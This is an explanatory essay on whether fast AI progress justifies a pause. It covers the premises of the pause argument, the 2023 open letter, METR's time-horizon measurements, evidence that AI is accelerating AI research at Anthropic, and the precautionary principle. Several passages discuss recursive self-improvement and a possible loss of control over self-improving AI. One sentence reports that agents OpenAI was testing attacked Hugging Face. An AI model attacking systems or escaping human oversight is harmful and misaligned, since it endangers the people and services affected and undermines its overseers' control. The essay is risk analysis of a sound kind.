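# Does rapid progress justify pausing a powerful technology?

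## What is the argument for pausing a technology because it is moving fast?

The argument from speed is that a powerful technology should be held back because it changes faster than people can work out its effects. Writers have made this argument about Victorian machinery, about genetic engineering and nanotechnology around 2000, and since 2023 mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Today its proponents usually call for a pause, which is a temporary stop to a defined kind of development.

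What grows, on this account, is capability: what a system can do, how hard the tasks are that it completes, and how reliably it completes them. Capability is a different thing from purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) contain an example. In 2022 researchers showed that a model meant to propose medicines could also propose new biochemical weapons. (The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology.)

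### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capability is growing fast.
2. Growth this fast makes the consequences unforeseeable within the response time, which is how long a society takes to notice a harm, agree on a remedy and put it in place.
3. Some of the possible consequences are severe and irreversible.
4. People who know this little about stakes this high should stop.
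5. A pause would supply the missing knowledge, or protection against the harm.

Therefore, developers should pause.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, so evidence could count for or against them. Premise 4 is a rule about how to decide, which no measurement can settle. Premise 3 also includes a value judgement, that the loss is severe, but the argument depends mostly on its factual claim that the loss is irreversible, because a society can repair a reversible harm even after the damage has appeared.

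Premise 2 compares how fast a technology improves with how long it takes to respond to a problem. If some measure of capability doubles in time D and a remedy takes time R to take effect, capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) in the meantime. With illustrative values of two years for R and six months for D, the technology is 16 times as capable by that measure when a rule takes effect as it was when the need for the rule arose. If D is four years instead, the factor is only about 1.4. The formula doesn't capture whether anyone could have predicted how the technology would develop, which also matters.

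In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is good support for premise 1 and for the claim that institutions are slow. It is weaker support for the claim that nobody can see what is coming, because a slow legislature with good forecasts could pass its laws early.

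The argument for a pause needs premise 5, which is easy to leave out. If waiting neither taught nor protected anyone, people would be just as ignorant when the pause ended, and premise 4 would then justify another one. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Learning by waiting is what people discover as time passes without developing the technology or using it more. Learning by doing is what they discover only by developing or using it further, at the risk of scaling up something dangerous that they cannot then scale back. A pause allows only learning by waiting. The paper adds that even if nobody learns anything, slower scaling leaves time to build institutions, write legal rules or develop technical fixes such as vaccines and AI safety research. Premise 5 can therefore hold because waiting protects people, even where it teaches them nothing.

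In AI, the prospect of recursive self-improvement bears on both premises 1 and 2. *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, uses the term to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a plainer version, that each new Claude could come from the Claude before it. If each successor were also a better researcher, the interval between versions might shrink, so that D in the formula above would fall over time. Human researchers would also do less of the work, and so might understand the result less well.

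Anthropic says this point has not arrived and is not inevitable. Its evidence concerns the share of work AI already does. According to Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase, and the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. These are the company's own figures, and the volume of code is only a loose proxy for research progress.

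### Two arguments that people confuse with it

Some people believe that a technology is too dangerous at any speed of development. A device that lets one person kill millions is no more acceptable in fifty years than in two, so the fitting remedy is a ban with no planned date or condition for lifting it. Other people object that the technology's current harms are unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute lists discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms of AI systems "of any capacity". The fitting remedy for these harms applies to products in use, because halting work on the next model leaves the current one on the market.

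If the same technology developed at a tenth of the pace, people would have ten times as long to study each step, and the argument from speed would lose most of its force. An objection to a doomsday weapon, or to a biased hiring system that firms use today, would be just as strong. Public appeals tend to combine these worries, which makes them hard to assess, because a critic can rebut the claim about speed without addressing the signatories' main reason for wanting a pause.

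### From Butler to the open letter

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early argument for checking the progress of machines because it is fast. The narrator translates a treatise by a writer from an imaginary country, who fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different" rather than any existing machine. The writer argues that machines have changed enormously in a few hundred years while animals and plants have hardly changed, and he expects no matching advance in human powers. He wants the movement checked "while we can still check it", because he thinks the chance to act may pass.

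This argument contains premise 1 and an early form of premise 2, but its remedy goes well beyond them. The writer would destroy the more advanced machines, though he admits that they are harmless, and he raises the idea of forbidding any further progress. He does not expect to learn anything by waiting, so he does not rely on premise 5 and names no point at which work could resume. It is unclear how far Butler shared these views, since he attributes them to a fictional author whose reasoning the narrator sometimes cannot follow.

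Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the theme in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He called for "relinquishment" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, meaning that he wanted to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Part of his argument was about speed. He expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day by 2030, thought the last step to self-replicating machines could come suddenly, and saw in the history of the atomic bomb a warning "that things will move too fast".

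Most of Joy's case, though, does not depend on the speed of progress, which is presumably why he asked for relinquishment rather than a delay. He argued that a robot or an engineered organism that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that small groups could misuse these technologies, because they require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities. The precedent he chose, the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, was not a pause either.

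The computer designer Danny Hillis answered Joy's point about speed over dinner, saying that changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future (2000)*, a reply from the same spring, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought it quite likely that within twenty years someone would make the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, but no one has done so. Premise 1 can therefore be false for a particular technology even when an informed insider believes it.

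The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 22, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, brought the argument to a wide public and has drawn 31,810 signatures. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

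The institute's stated reasons match the premises fairly closely. It said that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that the planning needed for such a large change was not happening. It framed premise 4 as a burden of proof, saying that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It also asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, which was a concern about the present as much as the future, and whether humanity should develop minds that might replace it, which many people would oppose at any pace.

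The letter supported premise 5 least. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted, including new regulators, liability rules and the tracking of large computing resources, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In the shorter term, it hoped that companies would use the time to coordinate and that the pause would help to channel political will. The letter therefore contained two exit conditions, or requirements for ending a pause. These were a date and a standard of justified confidence, and the institute gave no reason to expect that they would be met at the same time.

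No such pause followed. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported the reaction of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, nine days after the letter appeared. On September 22, when the six months would have ended, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) interviewed Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who now saw a British government summit as the best chance of slowing down. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He acknowledged that governments had acted, citing an American executive order and the European Union's AI Act, but judged that the technology had advanced faster. His assessment, which is an advocate's, fits premise 2's description of institutions as slow, but it leaves open whether six months without training would have closed any of the gap.

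### What would stop, and for how long

The word "pause" covers several different demands. A pause in the strict sense is meant to end, unlike a ban. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. A speed limit caps how far a technology may advance in a given period.

Koh and Sanguanmoo define the speed limit formally. In their model, the level of the technology in period t, ℓ(t), can rise or stay put but never fall. The regulator sets a ceiling c(t). A firm may choose any level up to the ceiling and faces a prohibitive penalty above it, so the technology can advance by at most c(t) − ℓ(t−1) in one period. In the "adaptive" version, the regulator moves the ceiling as evidence comes in. A pause is the special case in which c(t) = ℓ(t−1), so no advance is permitted. Choosing between pausing and pacing therefore means choosing how large a step to allow next, and a pause can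 end in response to new evidence rather than on a fixed date.

Actual proposals do not always match their labels. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, but it also endorsed an earlier OpenAI suggestion to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models, which is a speed limit. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with 134,015 signatures, demands a "prohibition" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. That makes it closer to a pause of unknown length than to a ban. *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* set the 2023 letter beside a rival appeal without such conditions, whose title said that a pause was not enough and that "We Need to Shut it All Down".

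A proposal must also specify whether it would stop research, training, deployment, or some combination of them. Research is the search for better methods. Training is the costly computation that turns a method and data into a working model. Deployment is the use of that model, whether the company sells access to it or runs it internally. The 2023 letter covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute suggested total computation as a workable proxy for that threshold, and said that other research and products already on the market could continue.

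If only training stops, researchers can keep improving their methods and companies can keep buying chips. This may produce an overhang, in which unused resources build up during the pause and allow a jump when it ends. If only public release stops, a company can still use its newest model internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place. Stopping research would close both gaps, but new ideas are far harder for outsiders to monitor than large computing clusters.

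### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 some of the companies racing to build AI were making the argument themselves. In the June post, which Scientific American quotes, Anthropic argued for having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development so that social institutions and safety research could keep up. By mid-September, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was covering a broader call from the industry, along with one expert's view that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Many critics doubt the motive. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of warning about disaster and then racing ahead anyway, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus saw the proposal as publicity before the company's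 stock market listing. They may be right about Anthropic, but the argument's five premises could be true even if Anthropic is insincere. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) makes the more substantive objection that, three years after the open letter, humanity has survived and American unemployment is 4.3%. This is fair evidence against anyone who predicted that GPT-4's successors would quickly bring ruin, but much weaker evidence against the claim that there is a small chance of irreversible harm. Even if the chance of catastrophe had been one in a thousand every month, there would have been about a 96% chance of getting through those 38 months without one. The systems that most worry advocates of a pause also haven't been built yet.

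## Does faster progress make consequences harder to foresee?

Several mechanisms could make premise 2 true by hiding a technology's consequences until it is too late to respond. The best known doesn't depend on speed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a society can change a young technology cheaply but does not yet know which changes it needs, because the effects appear only once many people use it. By then, firms and households have built their routines around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When smog became an obvious problem, for example, whole cities already depended on the car.

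Collingridge's dilemma applies whether a technology develops slowly or quickly. Faster progress makes it worse when people adopt the technology sooner but take just as long to recognise its harms, because the period when the technology is easy to change then ends earlier.

### How speed could outrun foresight

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others describe a related difficulty, the "pacing problem". Technology speeds up while the law stays slow or gets slower, as legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise their rules and courts take years to decide a case. Some technologies then fall under obsolete rules, and others under none.

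If a law takes 24 months to pass and enforce, a capability that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in that time, and one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold. Although the doubling time is only 3 months shorter, the technology ends up about six times as far beyond the version that lawmakers considered.

Good forecasts could make up for slow lawmaking, but errors about the growth rate compound too. If forecasters know only that the doubling time lies between D₁ and D₂, their highest and lowest forecasts for time T differ by a factor of 2^(T/D₁ − T/D₂). With a doubling time between 6 and 10 months, capability grows between 5-fold and 16-fold in two years, so the forecasts differ about 3-fold. With a doubling time between 3 and 5 months, capability grows between 28-fold and 256-fold, so the forecasts differ about 9-fold. The forecasters are equally well informed in both cases, since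 the longer doubling time is five thirds of the shorter one.

Faster progress makes it easier to predict when a technology will reach a given level. A 64-fold increase takes six doublings, which is 36 to 60 months in the slow case and 18 to 30 months in the fast one. Doubling the speed therefore halves the uncertainty about the date, from 24 months to 12. This would be enough to keep society safe if its institutions also worked twice as fast, but their response time doesn't necessarily shrink when the technology speeds up.

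When progress is faster, people also get less experience with each version before the next one arrives. If a harm takes a year of ordinary use to show up, a technology whose capability doubles every four months is eight times as capable by then, and the evidence is about a version that few people still use. The annual International AI Safety Report had a similar problem. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, AI advanced so quickly that Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who work on the report, had to publish an early update.

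Self-acceleration is a more serious problem for foresight, because it changes the pattern of progress as well as its speed. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement) recounts I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that there would be less and less time to check each new model's safety before it started helping to build the next.

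If a technology's next doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months. If each takes 10% more, because the easy improvements have run out, ten doublings take 64 months. After three doublings the two paths are less than two and a half months apart. Noisy measurements could easily hide a difference that small, so people could have good data and still not know which path they were on.

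### Fast trends can be regular

However, fast change can be easier to predict than slow change. The Earth's plates move a few centimetres a year, and nobody can say when the next large earthquake will come. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip keeps doubling at a regular rate, held up for more than 50 years. That progress was very fast, but it was regular enough for chip companies to plan around.

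AI progress looked similarly regular for years on its best-known measure, the task-completion time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

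METR fitted three curves to results for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential matched them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Strong self-acceleration would produce roughly a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Progress on this measure was therefore both fast and predictable up to March 2025.

Years of regular growth don't show when the regularity will end. METR chose not to fit an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore give very different ceilings.

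### What the measurements show in 2026

The trend seems to have steepened since then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Those figures imply a doubling about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

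The recent figures are very noisy, though. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. At a doubling time of four months, growing from 5 hours to 66 would take about 15 months, so METR could not place the model on its own trend to within a year of progress. The interval is this wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and a test can't measure a model's limit without tasks that the model fails. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is good evidence for premise 2, because the models became too capable for the test before METR had a harder one ready.

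The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it found a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Some critics reject the measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or endanger humanity, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, which usually involves other people and isn't scored automatically. But if the tasks were too easy by a constant factor, the doubling time would still be right. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels.

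A newer objection concerns the growth rate itself. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to estimate the models' 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. He compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Among the models that METR tested, a rise of about five points on that index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

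Naam's data have the big advantage of being closer to real work than METR's tasks, but the companies' own staff choose what to delegate. As the models improve, staff may delegate harder jobs of the same length, which could keep the success rate flat.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 assessing how much the company's AI research and development had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that, since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95%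 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. That drop fits Naam's suggestion that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its rivals, since a company can speed up in that way even if the frontier does not. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's further reasons for caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast.

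Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling would be a bigger deal than it sounds. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Her reasoning goes in steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
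2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two inputs matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

If researchers already work as though they had ten times the labour, and better models increase that further, progress could compound very quickly. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the result is very sensitive to the starting figure, because that figure is squared. If AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 1.4 times instead of two, the second step would require only twice the labour instead of four times.

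Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the speed-up is due to AI. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. A company whose researchers became much more productive would want to buy more research compute, and when he counts that purchase separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is compatible with METR's account, because METR ruled out training compute, while Tadepalli is describing research compute. The source of the speed-up matters for foresight because companies can increase research compute only as fast as they can pay for and obtain chips, whereas an improvement that comes from AI can immediately help produce the next one.

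Direct tests of AI on research tasks have had mixed results. Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar problem that METR set other models, starting from code that volunteers had already spent nearly two years optimising. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. AI may therefore be excellent at finding improvements that people haven't got round to, but much weaker at finding ones that skilled people have missed.

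Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure of ten. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

AI is probably helping Anthropic to go faster, but nobody outside the company can say with confidence by how much, partly because of secrecy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. He may be right, but disclosure to a trusted regulator would improve foresight without anybody having to slow down.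 Some uncertainty would remain even then. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and have little confidence in the conclusion.

### How forecasters have done

METR's result surprised several people who follow AI closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi wasn't surprised, because staff at the AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

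*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the forecast people argue about most. It described AI systems that could do software tasks lasting months by about now, and tasks lasting more than a year by the end of 2027. Whether it was too fast or too slow depends on the measure. Zvi judges that a twofold acceleration of research puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the real research tasks AI can complete are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. Both could be right, since Zvi is assessing the pace of research at Anthropic, and Naam how well AI does jobs at OpenAI and Google.

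For premise 2, forecasting errors in both directions are worse than a consistent bias, because if forecasters always underestimated AI, lawmakers could assume it would arrive sooner than predicted. When informed people disagree this much about what AI can do today, they are unlikely to agree on what it will do in two years.

### Forecasting consequences

Even a perfect forecast of a technology's capabilities would leave most of its consequences uncertain. An engineer who trusted Moore's law in 1975 could have made a good guess at how powerful a chip would be in 2005, but could not have used it to predict social media. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the social effects of powerful technologies come from complex interactions between people and the technology, so studying the technology alone is rarely enough to predict them. As examples from AI, it notes that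 few observers expected chatbots to become companions or to contribute to what people now call "AI psychosis", while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

This suggests that consequences are hard to foresee, but it's poor evidence that speed is the cause. The guide also lists the car among the technologies with unpredictable effects, and cars spread over decades. Slower research would not have revealed the harms of chatbot companions in advance, because people discovered those harms by using chatbots.

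The guide accompanies an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who argue, as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, that AI's large economic and social effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". They separate three stages, which Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion. They think diffusion is the slow stage and sets the pace of the effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, whose record on METR's chart won't be enough for American companies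 to hand over the work.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the calculations about lawmaking used the wrong doubling time. Suppose the best model's capability doubles every four months but its effects on society double only every three years. In the 24 months spent waiting for a law, the effects grow by a factor of about 1.6, and lawmakers have plenty of time to watch and respond. For gradual effects, such as changes in employment, I think this is the best reply to premise 2.

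AI is spreading quickly by some measures. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. At that last rate, revenue doubles every four months, the same doubling time Anthropic gives for capability. Revenue doesn't measure social effect, because a firm can pay for AI without changing much about how it works, but its growth does show that customers are not waiting decades to buy.

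Some consequences also require very little adoption. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme, and that defenders now struggle to patch the flaws fast enough. One organisation with a capable model can find flaws in software that everyone uses, even if few other organisations have adopted AI. July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not require wide adoption either, because the attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing. Recursive self-improvement requires even less adoption, because AI companies are the first users of their own models.

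A deeper disagreement is about what AI could become. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their account of how people and AI will divide work to "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Their argument works well for a tool that organisations have to choose, test and learn to use, but it would work much less well for a system that could find its own uses and carry them out. Forecasters disagree about whether anyone will build such a system.

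### What survives of premise 2

Faster progress shortens how far ahead people can usefully forecast. Suppose a law takes 24 months to pass, and lawmakers can cope with forecasts that differ by up to a factor of four. If the doubling time is between 6 and 10 months, forecasts stay within that range for 30 months, which is long enough to pass the law. If it is between 3 and 5 months, they stay within that range for only 15 months, and the law comes too late. The premise is true of a technology when forecasts stop being useful before people can respond.

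Faster progress in AI probably does make consequences harder to foresee when a few capable systems could cause the harm on their own, as with large-scale hacking or a loss of control over self-improving AI. The capabilities of these systems are growing fast, the rate of growth may be changing, and the best public measure is no longer reliable at the top of its range. The case is much weaker for effects that depend on millions of people and firms changing how they live and work. Those effects are hard to predict at any speed, but they usually give people more time to notice and respond.

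## When is not knowing the consequences a reason to stop?

Premise 2 alone doesn't show that anyone should stop, even if it is true of some AI systems and nobody can foresee in time what they will do. That conclusion also requires a rule about how to act when the consequences are unknown, and premise 4 is such a rule. The best-known rule of this kind is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy.

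### The precautionary principle

The most widely quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments agreed on. It says that when a threat is serious or irreversible, governments should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Asbestos, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, shows why they had good reason to want such a rule. Regulators disregarded its dangers because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

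A legislator who accepts the Rio wording can't reject an AI pause merely because nobody has proved that the next models are dangerous. But the wording doesn't give her a reason to support a pause, and she can still reject one because she thinks it costs too much for the protection it gives.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at a conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their version says that people should take precautions, whereas the earlier one said only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. It also drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter also puts the burden on the proposer.

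In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, like Rio's, but attacks strong ones, which he defines as requiring governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that such a rule gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. For example, the rule would forbid a regulator from either allowing or banning an AI system that diagnoses cancer. If she allows the system, some patients may die of its mistakes, and if she bans it, others may die of doctors' mistakes that it would have caught.

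Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems usable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities and forget that regulation has side effects. This is a fair warning to advocates of a pause, since a machine takeover is far more vivid than a cure that arrives five years late. But the same habits can make people complacent, because a danger nobody has lived through may be harder to imagine than the products AI companies advertise.

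### When the worst case should decide

Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of not knowing. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each is. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no precise probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they don't have a full list of outcomes. The standard advice, to choose the option with the best average result, needs probabilities and so works only under risk.

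The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that precaution should rest on the maximin rule, which needs no probabilities. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is much too timid. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the second had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

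Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions. He adapted the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the fourth himself:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that people could not accept.
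4. The outcomes they fear are realistic.

Few homeowners know the chance of a fire, but buying insurance makes sense because the premium is a small sacrifice and losing an uninsured house would be ruinous. An AI pause fits these conditions less well.

The condition about probabilities likely holds for the worst outcomes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study in which experts and forecasters estimated the risk of such outcomes from AI, and their 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

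The condition about realism is harder to meet. Philosophers generally agree that imagining a catastrophe is not enough to justify precautions against it, which Hopster notes Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". After July's attack on Hugging Face, large-scale hacking by AI agents clearly meets this condition. A loss of control over self-improving AI meets it only if someone can give a credible account of how it would happen. That is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because the less people can foresee, the harder it is for them to show that any particular catastrophe is realistic. Under complete ignorance, they could not apply maximin at all, because they would have no outcomes to compare. Advocates of a pause therefore need to claim that they know enough to identify a credible catastrophe, but too little to say how likely it is or how to prevent it.

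Whether people care little about the gains depends on the catastrophe and the length of the pause. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Human extinction is a plausible example, but a wave of cyberattacks isn't. A patient with an incurable disease has good reason to care about faster medical research. A six-month pause would also sacrifice much less than a permanent ban.

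The biggest problem is that a pause doesn't guarantee a minimum outcome, as house insurance does by paying out if the house burns down. If developers resume after six months on the same terms, the worst outcome of pausing is the same catastrophe six months later, so maximin gives little reason to pause. A permanent worldwide ban might rule out the catastrophe, provided existing models could not cause it. A pause passes Gardiner's test only if the extra time makes later development safe, so the case for a pause relies on premise 5.

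Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) raise a related difficulty in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. Rawls imagined one decision-maker choosing between two well-defined options, but climate policy has no single decision-maker, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like. AI presents much the same difficulty, because "pausing" is not a well-defined option until someone specifies which work must stop, and no single body can choose it on behalf of every developer.

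Other critics think that Gardiner's rule is of little use even where it applies. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the rule's conditions make the decision easy. Nearly any sensible rule supports a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, so the easy case doesn't show which rule to follow when the sacrifice is large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule doesn't capture how people think even about the easy cases. It argues that a handful of different practices from navigation do this better, and that they can't be ranked on a common scale of strictness.

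### Matching the precaution to the threat

According to Steel, critics of the precautionary principle argue that its weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that its strong form contradicts itself. A common repair is to count a threat only if the evidence for it reaches a set threshold. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm reaches the same threshold.

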